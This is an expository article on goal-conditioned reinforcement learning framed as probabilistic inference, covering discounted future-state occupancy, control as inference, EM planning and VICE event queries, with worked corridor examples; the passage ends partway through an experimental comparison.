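# Reaching goals as probabilistic inference over discounted future states

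## Specifying a goal instead of a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot arm, learns by trial and error which actions to take. In the standard form, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the designer instead specifies a state for the agent to reach, such as a box at a certain spot on a table. Some of these methods need no hand-written reward. They treat reaching the goal as an event with a probability and infer which actions make that event likely. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) gave an early version, which treats the actions as hidden variables and plans by computing their distribution given that the agent reaches the goal within a set number of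 steps.

Specifying a goal is appealing partly because rewards are hard to write. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites a project that needed a cost function with five fairly complicated, carefully weighted terms to train a robot to stack one brick on another. A reward can also encourage the wrong behavior. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats the textbook example of a vacuum cleaner robot that is rewarded for picking up dirt, and so can earn more reward by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

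### States, policies and returns

A state s describes the agent's situation fully enough that knowing the past would not improve predictions of the future. The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) are the probability distribution over the next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

With a reward function r(s, a), the return is the discounted sum

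r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Late rewards therefore count for less. (One can also read γ as the chance that a random clock keeps running for another step.) The Q-function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Qπ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Qπ(s′, a′)]

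with s′ drawn from the dynamics and a′ from the policy. The recursion matters in practice because an algorithm can estimate both sides from single transitions, including transitions that some other policy produced.

A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) takes the goal g as an extra input, so one policy serves many goals. The Q-function becomes Q(s, a, g). A goal can specify only part of the state. In the robot experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, for example, the goal is the position of an object, and the arm's joint angles can take any value.

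### Why a reward of 1 at the goal is not enough

The obvious way to turn a goal into a reward is to give 1 when s = g and 0 otherwise. *QHyer* (2026) still describes this indicator reward as the standard choice, and notes the usual complaint that most state-action pairs far from the goal yield no learning signal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues built a toy problem to isolate this difficulty. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random starting string into a random target string. The reward is −1 at every step until the strings match, which carries the same information as the indicator. A person who can see both strings can solve this by flipping the bits that differ, but a learner that has only the reward must reach the target by chance, among 2ⁿ strings, before it learns anything. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task only up to n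 = 13. For n above 40, where there are more than a trillion strings, they expect standard algorithms to fail because the agent will never receive a reward other than −1. Better exploration does not help much because the space is too large to search.

A designer could reward the agent for getting closer to the target, for instance with minus the squared distance. This works for bit strings, but the designer must again write a reward by hand, and on harder tasks nobody may know the right distance. The paper instead used hindsight relabelling, which trains the agent on past experience as if a state it reached had been the goal. With this change, the same agent solved the task up to n = 50.

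In continuous spaces, more experience may not solve the problem. Suppose the state is a position given by real numbers, and the policy or the dynamics add some continuous noise. The probability of landing on one exact point is then zero at every step, so the expected return is also zero. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) note in *C-Learning* that in any stochastic, continuous environment, the Q-function of the indicator reward is zero for every policy, state and action, so even an algorithm that learned it perfectly would have no basis for preferring one action to another.

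Engineers usually get around this by rewarding the agent for coming within a tolerance ε of the goal. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) shows that with noise in n dimensions, the chance of hitting the target region shrinks like εⁿ, and the values shrink with it. In six dimensions, a tolerance ten times tighter makes success about a million times rarer. In the paper's experiments, Q-learning with the goal as an input stopped learning at n = 6. Deterministic environments are a partial exception. If some action leads exactly to the goal, the optimal Q-function stays positive even at ε = 0, but an agent that explores with continuous random actions will still almost never observe the reward.

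The zero is partly an artefact of units, and rescaling the reward fixes that part. Blier and Ollivier divide the reward by the volume of the target region and let ε go to zero. The limit is a Dirac reward, an infinitely tall spike at the goal, and the values become probability densities (probability per unit of volume) instead of probabilities. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) applies a similar rescaling for the same reason. Densities are good enough for choosing actions because they rank the actions correctly for a fixed goal. But rescaling alone doesn't help a learner that relies on observing rewards, because the rewards it observes are still almost always zero and, very rarely, enormous.

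A smoother alternative pays for the chance of success instead of for success. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

r(s, a, g) = (1−γ) p(g | s, a)

where p(g | s, a) is the one-step goal likelihood, the probability or density of landing on g at the very next step. This needs no distance and no tolerance, and it is not zero everywhere when the noise is continuous. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) uses the same definition. The price, as *QHyer* points out, is that nobody observes this reward directly. The agent experiences a transition, not its probability, so some model has to estimate the density.

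### The optimality variable

Probability can enter earlier, in the statement of the problem itself. The usual way of doing this is control as inference, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, set out in a widely used tutorial. Levine adds to each time step a binary variable Oₜ, which equals 1 if the step is "optimal", and defines its probability as

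p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

A reward of 0 gives probability 1, and a reward of −2 gives about 0.14. A positive reward would give a probability above 1, so the designer first subtracts the largest possible reward from every reward. The designer then assumes that Oₜ = 1 at every step and infers which trajectories would explain it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory given this assumption is proportional to its ordinary probability times the exponential of its total reward. In a deterministic world, this inference yields the policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The construction is still in textbook use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents it with the reward divided by a temperature, and *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) presents it with an explicit shift that keeps the probability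 at most one.

This does little for a designer who hoped to avoid writing a reward, because the reward is still in the exponent. Nobody observes Oₜ, either. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, groups optimality variables with "fictitious observations" and shows that they can change the resulting policy. For example, one action might give a reward of 1 with probability r₁, and another might give the same reward with probability r₂. The optimality variable weights each action by the average of its exponentiated reward, while entropy-regularized learning uses the exponential of its average reward. With r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0, the first action gets probability 0.65 with the optimality variable and 0.62 with entropy-regularized learning. The difference is small here, but it comes entirely from using exp(reward) as a likelihood.

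Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) are harsher in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*. They call the exponential "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" and object that the resulting "posterior" does not account for the agent's uncertainty about its environment. In their example, an agent must walk along a chain of L states to find out whether the last one is good or bad. An algorithm built on the optimality variable takes a number of episodes exponential in L to reach the last state, while a proper Bayesian agent reaches it in the first episode.

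### Conditioning on something that can happen

If rewards are log-probabilities of some event, the designer must say which event. Fu and colleagues raised this issue about the optimality variable and proposed that designers specify events directly. In *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021) define the event as the state at a certain future time being equal to g. An observer can check whether this happened, and its probability follows from the dynamics and the policy without any exponentiated reward. This answers the objection about arbitrariness but not the one about uncertainty, because the derivation still treats the dynamics as given.

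The inference starts from a prior policy p(a | s), the action distribution one assumes before conditioning on success. It is often uniform. The posterior is the distribution over actions after conditioning on the goal event. A one-step case shows all the parts. An agent has a single move, "right" reaches the goal with probability 0.8, "left" reaches it with probability 0.1, and the prior policy picks each half the time. The probability of the goal event is

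p(g) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

and its logarithm, −0.80, is the log evidence. (All logarithms here are natural.) Bayes' rule gives "right" a posterior probability of 0.40 / 0.45 = 8/9.

With many steps and a large state space nobody can compute the posterior by enumeration, so one searches for an approximation q. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) log(q(a) / p(a))

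which is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. The difficulty is that measuring the divergence from the posterior seems to require the posterior. An identity gets around this:

E_q[log p(g | a)] − KL(q ‖ prior) = log p(g) − KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side contains only things one can estimate: how likely the chosen actions make the goal, and how far q has moved from the prior policy. The right side shows that this quantity never exceeds the log evidence, and hence its name, the variational bound. Since log p(g) does not depend on q, raising the bound brings q closer to the posterior. For the single move above:

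| Policy q | Probability of "right" | Chance of reaching the goal | Variational bound | Gap to log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 0.50 | 0.45 | −1.26 | 0.46 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.92 | 0.12 |
| Posterior | 0.89 | 0.72 | −0.80 | 0 |

Always going right reaches the goal more often than the policy that scores highest on the bound, but it incurs a KL penalty of log 2, about 0.69, for departing completely from the prior policy. The prior therefore influences the result. If it had favoured "left" nine to one, the posterior would have chosen "right" only 47% of the time. Levine notes that one can absorb a non-uniform prior into the reward. Conversely, a designer who writes no reward can still express preferences, perhaps by accident, through the prior policy.

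Over longer trajectories, conditioning on success changes beliefs about the environment's transitions as well as about actions, because lucky transitions are over-represented among the trajectories that reach the goal. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) lists this "optimistic inference" as a known challenge, and *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) describes the same over-optimism about the environment. The standard fix, used by Levine and by Rudner and colleagues, is to let q change only the policy and keep the dynamics at their true values. The bound then generally stays below the log evidence even at its maximum.

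The repair is not obviously right for goals, though. Suppose a gamble leads with equal probability to a state where success is certain or to one where the chance of success is 1 in 10,000, while a safe action leads to a state where the chance is 1 in 10. The logarithms of these chances are 0, −9.2 and −2.3. If they were rewards, the gamble would be worth −4.6 on average, so the safe action would be better and an inference that favoured the gamble would be too optimistic. But if they are log-probabilities of reaching the goal, the gamble succeeds about five times as often as the safe action, and averaging the logarithms favours the wrong action.

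### A world of three cells

For example, suppose a corridor has cells 0, 1 and 2, the goal is cell 2, and the agent can move left or right. The agent lands in the intended cell with probability 0.8 and in each of the other two with probability 0.1. If it tries to move into a wall, the intended cell is its current one. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

| Current cell | Action | Next cell 0 | Next cell 1 | Next cell 2 (goal) |
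|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | right | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | left | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | left | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The last column is the one-step goal likelihood. The single move worked through above is the choice in cell 1. The agent can leave the goal after reaching it. Even if it keeps choosing right in cell 2, it slips out with probability 0.2 at each step.

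## The discount factor as a random stopping time

Suppose a clock starts when the agent does. After each move, it stops with probability 1−γ, regardless of what the agent has done or how long the clock has run. The probability that the agent is at the goal when the clock stops is a discounted sum of rewards, so ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate and maximize it.

To stop right after move k, the clock must keep running through the first k−1 moves, so the probability is (1−γ)γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.9, the clock stops after the first move 10% of the time, after the second 9%, and after the third 8.1%. The stopping time has a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1−γ), which is 10 moves for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

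### Occupancy and its recursion

Discounted future-state occupancy, or occupancy for short, is the probability of finding the agent in a given state when the clock stops. (In a continuous space it is a density.) For an agent that takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on, the occupancy of the goal g is

Mπ(g | s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γ^(k−1) P(sₖ = g | s, a), for k = 1, 2, ...

where sₖ is the state after k moves. Averaging over the policy's choice of first action gives Mπ(g | s), the occupancy from a state.

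The occupancies of all states add up to 1, because the clock stops exactly once and the agent is then in exactly one state. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) proves this with matrices. Let P hold the transition probabilities between states under π. The occupancies Mπ(g | s) are then the entries of (1−γ)P(I − γP)⁻¹. Each row of P sums to 1, so multiplying (I − γP)⁻¹ by a vector of ones gives 1/(1−γ) in every entry. Multiplying the result by P leaves it unchanged, and the factor 1−γ makes every entry 1.

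Inverting a matrix is impractical when there are very many states, and impossible when nobody knows P. A recursion avoids the problem. The first term of the sum, k = 1, is (1−γ)p(g | s, a). In every later term, the agent has already moved to some state s′ and chosen an action a′ there, and it has k−1 moves left. Taking one factor of γ out of these terms leaves the original sum, now starting from s′ and a′. Therefore

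Mπ(g | s, a) = (1−γ) p(g | s, a) + γ E[Mπ(g | s′, a′)]

The current move is the last with probability 1−γ, in which case only the one-step goal likelihood matters. Otherwise the agent continues and faces the same problem from a new state, because the probability of stopping doesn't depend on how many moves it has already made.

This is the Bellman equation with (1−γ)p(g | s, a) as the reward. Occupancy and the Q-function for that reward thus satisfy the same equation, and they are equal if the equation has only one bounded solution. Suppose it had two, and let D be their difference. The reward cancels, which leaves D(s, a) = γ E[D(s′, a′)]. If m is the largest absolute value of D, then m is at most γm, and since γ is less than 1, m must be zero. So

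Qπ(s, a, g) = Mπ(g | s, a)

In their paper on contrastive learning, Eysenbach and colleagues prove this by adding up the rewards. The expected reward at step t is (1−γ) times the probability that the agent is at the goal one step later. Multiplying by γᵗ and summing over t gives the occupancy.

*FOCA* (2026), which traces the recursion back to work by Dayan in 1993, uses an indicator reward, which is 1−γ when the next state is the goal and 0 otherwise. In a finite world, the average of this reward for a given state and action is the smooth reward, (1−γ)p(g | s, a), so both rewards have the same Q-function. A learner that receives only the indicator reward estimates this Q-function from a noisier signal.

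An agent that maximizes occupancy should reach the goal and stay there, or at least keep returning, because the observer looks only once, at a random time. *GCHR* (2025) distinguishes occupancy from a measure based on the agent's first arrival at the goal.

### Drawing samples, and where to start counting

Sampling from the occupancy requires no reward and no model. One draws k from the geometric distribution, runs the policy for k steps, and records the state. With a stored trajectory, one picks a time step, draws k, and takes the state k steps later. Contrastive RL and the simplest version of C-learning get their examples of future states this way.

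The trajectory must come from the policy whose occupancy one wants. As Eysenbach and colleagues point out in *C-Learning*, this rules out even experience that the same goal-conditioned policy produced while pursuing a different goal. The recursion avoids this restriction because it needs only single transitions and a fresh action a′ from the policy under study.

Papers disagree about where to start counting. In the convention used here, the observer can look for the first time after one move. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) also counts the present state, with weight 1−γ. If N is the occupancy under that convention, then

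N(g | s, a) = (1−γ) 1{s = g} + γ M(g | s, a)

where 1{s = g} equals 1 if the agent is already at the goal and 0 otherwise. The action affects only M, so both conventions rank actions in the same order, but the numbers differ.

Some papers mix conventions. The definition in *C-Learning* starts at step 1 with weights (1−γ)γᵏ, which add up to γ instead of 1. Its sampling formula starts at step 0, and its recursion is the one above. The proof in the contrastive-learning paper counts the initial state and drops a factor of γ when it shifts the index. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) follows that proof closely but puts the missing factor into the reward. These slips do not change which action is best, but a programmer who takes the sampler from one formula and the recursion from another will estimate two slightly different quantities.

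### Occupancy in the three-cell world

In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, solving the recursion for three simple policies gives these occupancies of the goal, cell 2:

| Policy | From cell 0 | From cell 1 | From cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.667 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Left or right at random | 0.303 | 0.342 | 0.354 |
| Always left | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

One can check the first entry by hand. From cell 0, a move to the right lands on the goal with probability 0.1. If the clock keeps running, the agent continues from cell 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The occupancy is therefore

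0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.667 + 0.8 × 0.737 + 0.1 × 0.737) = 0.667

Always going left has a value of 0.1 from every cell because each move left has a 10% chance of ending on the goal, whatever the stopping time. For the policy that always goes right, starting at the goal (cell 2) is no better than starting next to it (cell 1), because the stopping time is never before the first move and moving right has the same outcomes in both cells. If the starting state also counted, this policy's values from cells 1 and 2 would be 0.663 and 0.763.

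### A mixture of finite problems

Because occupancy equals the Q-function, reaching a goal can be treated as a reward problem. Conversely, any problem with bounded rewards can be turned into a problem of making one event likely, as Toussaint and Storkey (2006) showed in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*. They treat the number of steps, which Attias had fixed in advance, as another unknown. They assume that the dynamics and rewards are known, and look for the best policy.

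In the original problem, the agent acts forever and can earn a reward at every step. The paper replaces this with a collection of finite problems, one for each length T = 0, 1, 2, and so on. In the problem of length T, the agent makes T moves, chooses one last action, and then receives a single binary reward r. The probability that r = 1 is the expected reward that the original problem assigns to that last state and action. (Rewards outside the range from 0 to 1 must first be rescaled.) All the finite problems share the same starting state, dynamics and policy. The agent faces one of them, with prior probability

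P(T) = γ^T (1−γ)

The proof of equivalence is short. Let r_T be the reward at step T of the original problem, and let V be the expected return, called the value. Then

P(r = 1) = Σ P(T) P(r = 1 | T) = (1−γ) Σ γ^T E[r_T] = (1−γ) V

The second equality holds because the finite problem of length T and the first T steps of the original problem are the same random process. The policy that makes the observation r = 1 most likely therefore also has the highest expected return.

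If the reward probability is the one-step goal likelihood p(g | s, a), then r = 1 means that the agent lands on the goal on move T+1. The likelihood of r = 1 then equals the occupancy of the goal, with k = T+1.

This construction uses no exponential. With the optimality variable, the probabilities of "optimal" steps multiply along a trajectory, so rewards have to be log probabilities. Here the possible trajectory lengths are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add, and the reward can itself be a probability. The objective also handles the earlier gamble correctly, because it averages probabilities rather than their logarithms.

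Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006) note in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, a longer report from the same year, that the mixture loses the original problem's correlation between rewards at neighbouring steps, because it puts those rewards in separate problems. This does not affect the best policy, since the expected return is a sum of separate expectations.

### Finding the policy by expectation-maximization

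Since the objective is now a likelihood, Toussaint and Storkey can maximize it with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard algorithm for models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variables are the length T and all the later states and actions. EM alternates between two steps. The E-step keeps the policy fixed and infers the hidden variables, given that r = 1, and the M-step uses the result to improve the policy.

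The E-step might seem to require a separate calculation for every T, but two passes are enough. A forward pass computes αₜ(x), the probability of being in state x after t moves. A backward pass computes β_τ(x), the probability of earning the reward from state x with τ moves left. Neither depends on the total length. For any t and τ that add up to T, the probability of success in the problem of length T is

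P(r = 1 | T) = Σ αₜ(x) β_τ(x), summed over states x

The algorithm can therefore extend both passes together until longer problems contribute almost nothing, without a maximum length set in advance. By Bayes' rule, the passes also give a posterior distribution over T, which describes when a successful agent is likely to have succeeded.

The exact M-step replaces each action probability by its posterior:

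π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) Q_old(s, a)

where Q_old is the Q-function of the old policy. The paper also derives a greedy M-step, which gives all the probability to the action with the highest Q-value. With exact inference, the greedy version makes the same updates as policy iteration, a classical algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the actions that look best under that evaluation. EM in general guarantees only a local optimum, but policy iteration finds a global one, so the greedy version does too.

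Because of this equivalence, the inference view only gives an existing algorithm for a small problem with known dynamics. The authors see the benefit in problems where exact inference takes too much computation, since any approximate method can be used for the E-step instead.

### Why conditioning once is not enough

The exact M-step shows the result of simply conditioning on success, as in the single-move example. Suppose the prior policy in the corridor is uniform. The middle columns below give the goal's occupancy if the agent makes the stated first move and then moves at random.

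| Current cell | First move left | First move right | Posterior probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.316 | 52.0% |
| 1 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 57.5% |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.393 | 55.5% |

For the single move from cell 1, the posterior probability of "right" was 8/9. With γ = 0.9, the posterior for the same move is much closer to one half. The agent now makes ten moves on average before the observer looks, and the later moves are random, so the first move has little influence on the outcome and success is weak evidence that it was "right".

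An agent that adopts this posterior as its policy reaches occupancies of only 0.342, 0.387 and 0.398 from the three cells, compared with 0.667, 0.737 and 0.737 for always going right. To reach the optimum, one has to condition repeatedly, using each posterior as the next prior. Each round improves the later moves, but the policy in cell 0 takes about 60 rounds to choose "right" 99% of the time. The greedy M-step reaches the optimum in one round, because "right" has the higher value in every cell from the start.

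Conditioning on success once shows what a successful agent probably did, assuming it behaved according to the prior policy. Repeating the conditioning searches for the policy under which success is most likely, and the prior policy's influence fades with each round. Some influence remains because the exact update multiplies the old probabilities, so an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

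### The maze experiments

Toussaint and Storkey tested the greedy algorithm on a maze of 100 × 100 cells. The agent could move north, south, east or west, or stay in place, and each action led to a random transition with probability 0.2. Walls were traps that ended the attempt in failure. The paper compared five rounds of EM with value iteration and policy iteration for two pairs of start and goal cells, and measured computation by counting how often each algorithm looked up a transition probability.

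EM needed far fewer lookups than the two older methods, and all three found the same policy in the states that the agent had a real chance of visiting. The saving came from the forward pass, which identifies the states the agent can reach from the start so that the algorithm can skip the rest. The authors warn against overstating this advantage, because one could add a similar forward pass to the older methods.

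The experiment used γ = 1, so it did not test the geometric prior γ^T(1−γ), which is then zero for every length. Toussaint and colleagues say they instead made all lengths below some very large constant equally likely. In practice the passes ended much sooner: in round k, the algorithm considered lengths up to 1 + 0.2k times the shortest one with any chance of success. The maze experiment therefore shows that planning works with an unknown arrival time, but provides little evidence about discounting.

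A smaller maze in the longer report shows why the choice of stopping-time distribution matters. It has 15 × 20 cells and three routes from start to goal. The shortest route is very risky because it follows a narrow aisle between two walls, and the longest is the safest. A random walk succeeded with probability 0.000015. After one, two, three and four rounds of EM, the probability was 0.17, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.61. The posterior over arrival times had several peaks, which correspond to the different routes, and trying to arrive earlier lowered the chance of reaching the goal.

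The discount factor determines how much speed matters relative to reliability. Suppose one route takes 15 moves and succeeds 60% of the time, another takes 40 moves and succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent stays at the goal once it arrives. The longer route is better with γ = 0.99, where its occupancy is about 0.61 and the shorter route's is 0.52, but worse with γ = 0.98, where the values are about 0.41 and 0.45. The two routes are equally good when γ is about 0.984.

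*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same effect in tasks that end on success or failure, where discounting favours early success even if the overall chance of success is no higher. Setting γ = 1 removes the bias in such tasks. If γ must be lower, the bias is at most ξ when γ is at least (1−ξ)^(1/H), where H is the maximum number of steps. For example, a γ of about 0.9995 or more keeps the bias to at most 0.05 over 100 steps.

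### What the clock stands for

Sometimes the clock is real. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the examples of someone shutting down a robot and of an engine failing because of the weather. If the time of such an event has a geometric distribution, then the expected sum of undiscounted rewards before the event equals the ordinary discounted return. One can picture this as an extra state that the agent enters with probability 1−γ at each step, never leaves, and earns nothing in. (The usual name is an absorbing state.)

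In this picture the agent collects rewards until the clock stops, while occupancy depends only on where the agent is at the end. Expected total reward and occupancy differ by the factor 1−γ. Under the policy that always goes right from cell 1, the agent lands on the goal 7.37 times on average before the clock stops. Dividing by the mean run of 10 moves gives an occupancy of 0.737. Toussaint and colleagues describe the occupancy version as an agent that does not know its life span and receives a single reward at death, "say, going to heaven or hell".

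More often, the environment has no random stopping time, and γ is a modelling device. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting. It keeps infinite sums finite, makes the Bellman recursion converge, and reduces the variance of some estimates. But the designer has to choose γ, because the task doesn't specify it. In Dewanto and Gallagher's Q-learning experiments, a higher γ slowed convergence, while a lower one led to policies with a worse long-run average reward.

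When the agent is pursuing a goal, the choice of γ determines what it optimizes. At γ = 0, occupancy is the one-step goal likelihood, which is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8 for going right in the three cells. As γ approaches 1, occupancy approaches the long-run fraction of time the agent spends at the goal, which is 0.73 from every cell. Intermediate values mix these two objectives in proportions the designer may never have considered.

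A third reading treats the clock as a real risk of unknown size. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on an argument by Sozou from 1998. If the run ends at a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of surviving until time t is e^(−λt), so γ = e^(−λ). (Linzner and Koeppl (2019), in *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes*, use the corresponding continuous-time prior over lengths.) Now suppose the agent does not know λ and gives it an exponential prior with mean k. Averaging the survival curve over this prior gives

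S(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting, which often describes people and animals better than exponential discounting does. Its curve has a much longer tail than an exponential curve. With a known hazard of 0.1, the chance of surviving 10 time units is 37%, and the chance of surviving 100 is about 0.005%. If the hazard is unknown and 0.1 is only the mean of its prior, the chances are 50% and 9%. Most of the runs that last that long had a low hazard all along.

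Hyperbolic discounting can reverse preferences. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, many people would take $1 million today over a stranger's promise of $1.1 million tomorrow. If the dates are 365 and 366 days away, many of the same people would wait the extra day. An exponential discounter would make the same choice in both cases.

Reversals also mean the simple recursion fails. It required a memoryless stopping time, but here each step the agent survives is evidence that the hazard is low. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) shows that the value function and the best policy then depend on elapsed time as well as on the state. Schultheis and colleagues criticize the method of Fedus and colleagues, which combines Q-functions for many discount factors, because its policy stays fixed over time and so cannot reproduce the reversals.

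They also show that under the curve 1/(1 + kt), the expected total of a steady positive reward is infinite. But the occupancy, the probability of being at the goal at the stopping time, still cannot exceed 1, because the clock eventually stops and so the probabilities of the possible stopping times add up to 1.

All of these clocks run independently of what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher object that a constant γ may misdescribe termination that depends on states or actions. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 5 moves along a ledge, with a 30% chance of falling on the way, or in 8 moves over safe ground, and stays at the goal once it arrives. If the ledge is the only danger, the probability of success is 70% by the ledge and 100% by the safe route. If a clock with γ = 0.9 stands in for the danger, these probabilities become 0.66 and 0.48, because the clock has the same chance of stopping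 at every move, wherever the move takes place.

One remedy is to model the danger in the dynamics, as Toussaint and Storkey did when they made walls into traps. The designer must then know where the dangers are, or the agent must learn this from experience. This remedy also keeps γ as a separate preference for speed, so in the ledge example the agent takes the safe route only if γ is above about 0.89. Another remedy is to let the survival probability vary with the state, as *AdaGamma* (2026) does.

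## Which event counts as reaching the goal

The clock determines when the agent's state is checked, but the designer must also decide what counts as success. "Reaching the goal" can mean being there when the clock stops, which occupancy measures, having been there at least once, or staying there throughout. The best policy can depend on which of these events the designer chooses.

### Every step, one step or any step

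Fu and colleagues make this a choice between three queries in their framework, variational inverse control with events (VICE). At each step an event happens with a probability p that depends on the current state and action. The designer conditions on one of three statements about a run of T steps:

- the event happens at every step (the ALL query);
- the event happens at one given step t* (the AT query);
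- the event happens at least once (the ANY query).

The ALL query suits tasks such as balancing on a unicycle or keeping a car from crashing, while the AT query suits tasks where only the final configuration matters. For reaching a goal, Fu and colleagues usually prefer the ANY query, since the user often doesn't care when the agent arrives and doesn't need it to arrive more than once.

Suppose an agent can choose between two three-step routes. The event has probability 0.5 at every step of the first route, and probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99 at the three steps of the second.

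| Event | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.125 | 0.0001 |
| At step 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| At least once | 0.875 | 0.990 |
| At one step chosen at random | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The first route is better for the first and last events, and the second for the other two. Occupancy belongs in the last row because it is the AT query with t* drawn from a geometric distribution.

Each query has its own recursion. Let B be the probability that the rest of the run satisfies the query, given the current state and action, if the agent then follows the prior policy. Let B′ be the same probability one step later.

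| Event | Recursion |
|---|---|
| At every step | B = p E[B′] |
| At step t* | B = E[B′] before t*, and B = p at t* |
| At least once | B = p + (1−p) E[B′] |
| When the clock stops (occupancy) | B = (1−γ) p + γ E[B′] |

Fu and colleagues write the first three with logarithms. With Q = log B, and V as the logarithm of the next state's probability, the ALL query becomes

Q = log p + log E[exp(V)]

This is ordinary control as inference with log p as the reward. The ANY query becomes

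Q = log(p + (1−p) E[exp(V)])

which does not correspond to the usual entropy-regularized problem. Both versions are optimistic about luck in a random world, so the paper also derives variational versions that hold the dynamics at their true values.

The ANY recursion accounts only for future events, so the resulting policy keeps seeking the event even after it has happened. Fu and colleagues note that this does not affect whether the agent succeeds, and they show how to correct the behavior by tracking the probability that the event has already happened. With or without this correction, the agent has no incentive under the ANY query to stay at the goal.

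Discounting also depends on the query. The paper adds an absorbing state that the agent enters with probability 1−γ at each step. For the ALL query, the event is certain in that state, so an early end does no harm. For the ANY query, the event is impossible there, so an early end means failure. The discounted ANY recursion for a single trajectory is

Q = γ log(p + (1−p) exp(Q′)) + (1−γ) log p

where Q′ is the value one step later. This averages two logarithms, which causes trouble when the event is a hard fact such as "the agent is in cell 2". In every other cell p = 0, so log p is minus infinity, and so is Q, even if the agent reaches the goal on the next move. Averaging the probabilities first would give p + γ(1−p)B′, which has no such problem. The published form therefore needs events whose probability is positive everywhere.

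Soft events cause another problem for the ANY query, which treats the steps of a trajectory as independent chances. Suppose a cleaning robot's camera images imply a 5% probability that a room is clean. If the robot looks at the same room for 100 steps, the query gives a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, that the room was clean at least once. But looking at the room repeatedly does not make it more likely to be clean. The independence assumption is reasonable if p describes chance in the world, but not if it describes the robot's uncertainty about an unchanging fact.

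### Learning the event from examples of success

A designer may not be able to write p as a formula, especially if the robot sees only images. VICE learns it from examples in which the event happened. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train a classifier D to distinguish the examples of success from these recordings. D has the form p/(p + π), where p is the learned event model and π is the policy's probability of the action.
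3. Improve the policy under the chosen query, using log D − log(1−D) as the reward. This equals log p − log π, the event's log-probability plus a bonus for randomness.

The query determines which examples the user should supply. The ALL query assumes that the event happens throughout, so it requires full demonstrations. The AT query needs only examples from the given step, and the ANY query needs only examples from the first moment of success. With these two queries, the user can show a robot the desired result without showing how to achieve it.

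A simpler approach is to train a classifier once, using examples of success and states from a random policy, and then keep it fixed. But the agent can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. VICE makes this harder by continually adding the current policy's states as negative examples. The justification for VICE is approximate, since it ignores changes in how often the policy visits each state.

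### What the experiments compare

Fu and colleagues first compared the ALL and ANY queries using hand-written event probabilities that fall exponentially with distance from the target. In the HalfCheetah task, a simulated running robot must reach a position, and in the Lobber task, a robot arm must throw a block to a target. They averaged the results over five trials.

| Task | Query | Average distance | Minimum distance |
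|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | ALL | 1.33 | 2.01 |
| HalfCheetah | ANY | 1.35 | 0.97 |
| Lobber | ALL | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Lobber | ANY | 0.61 | 0.25 |

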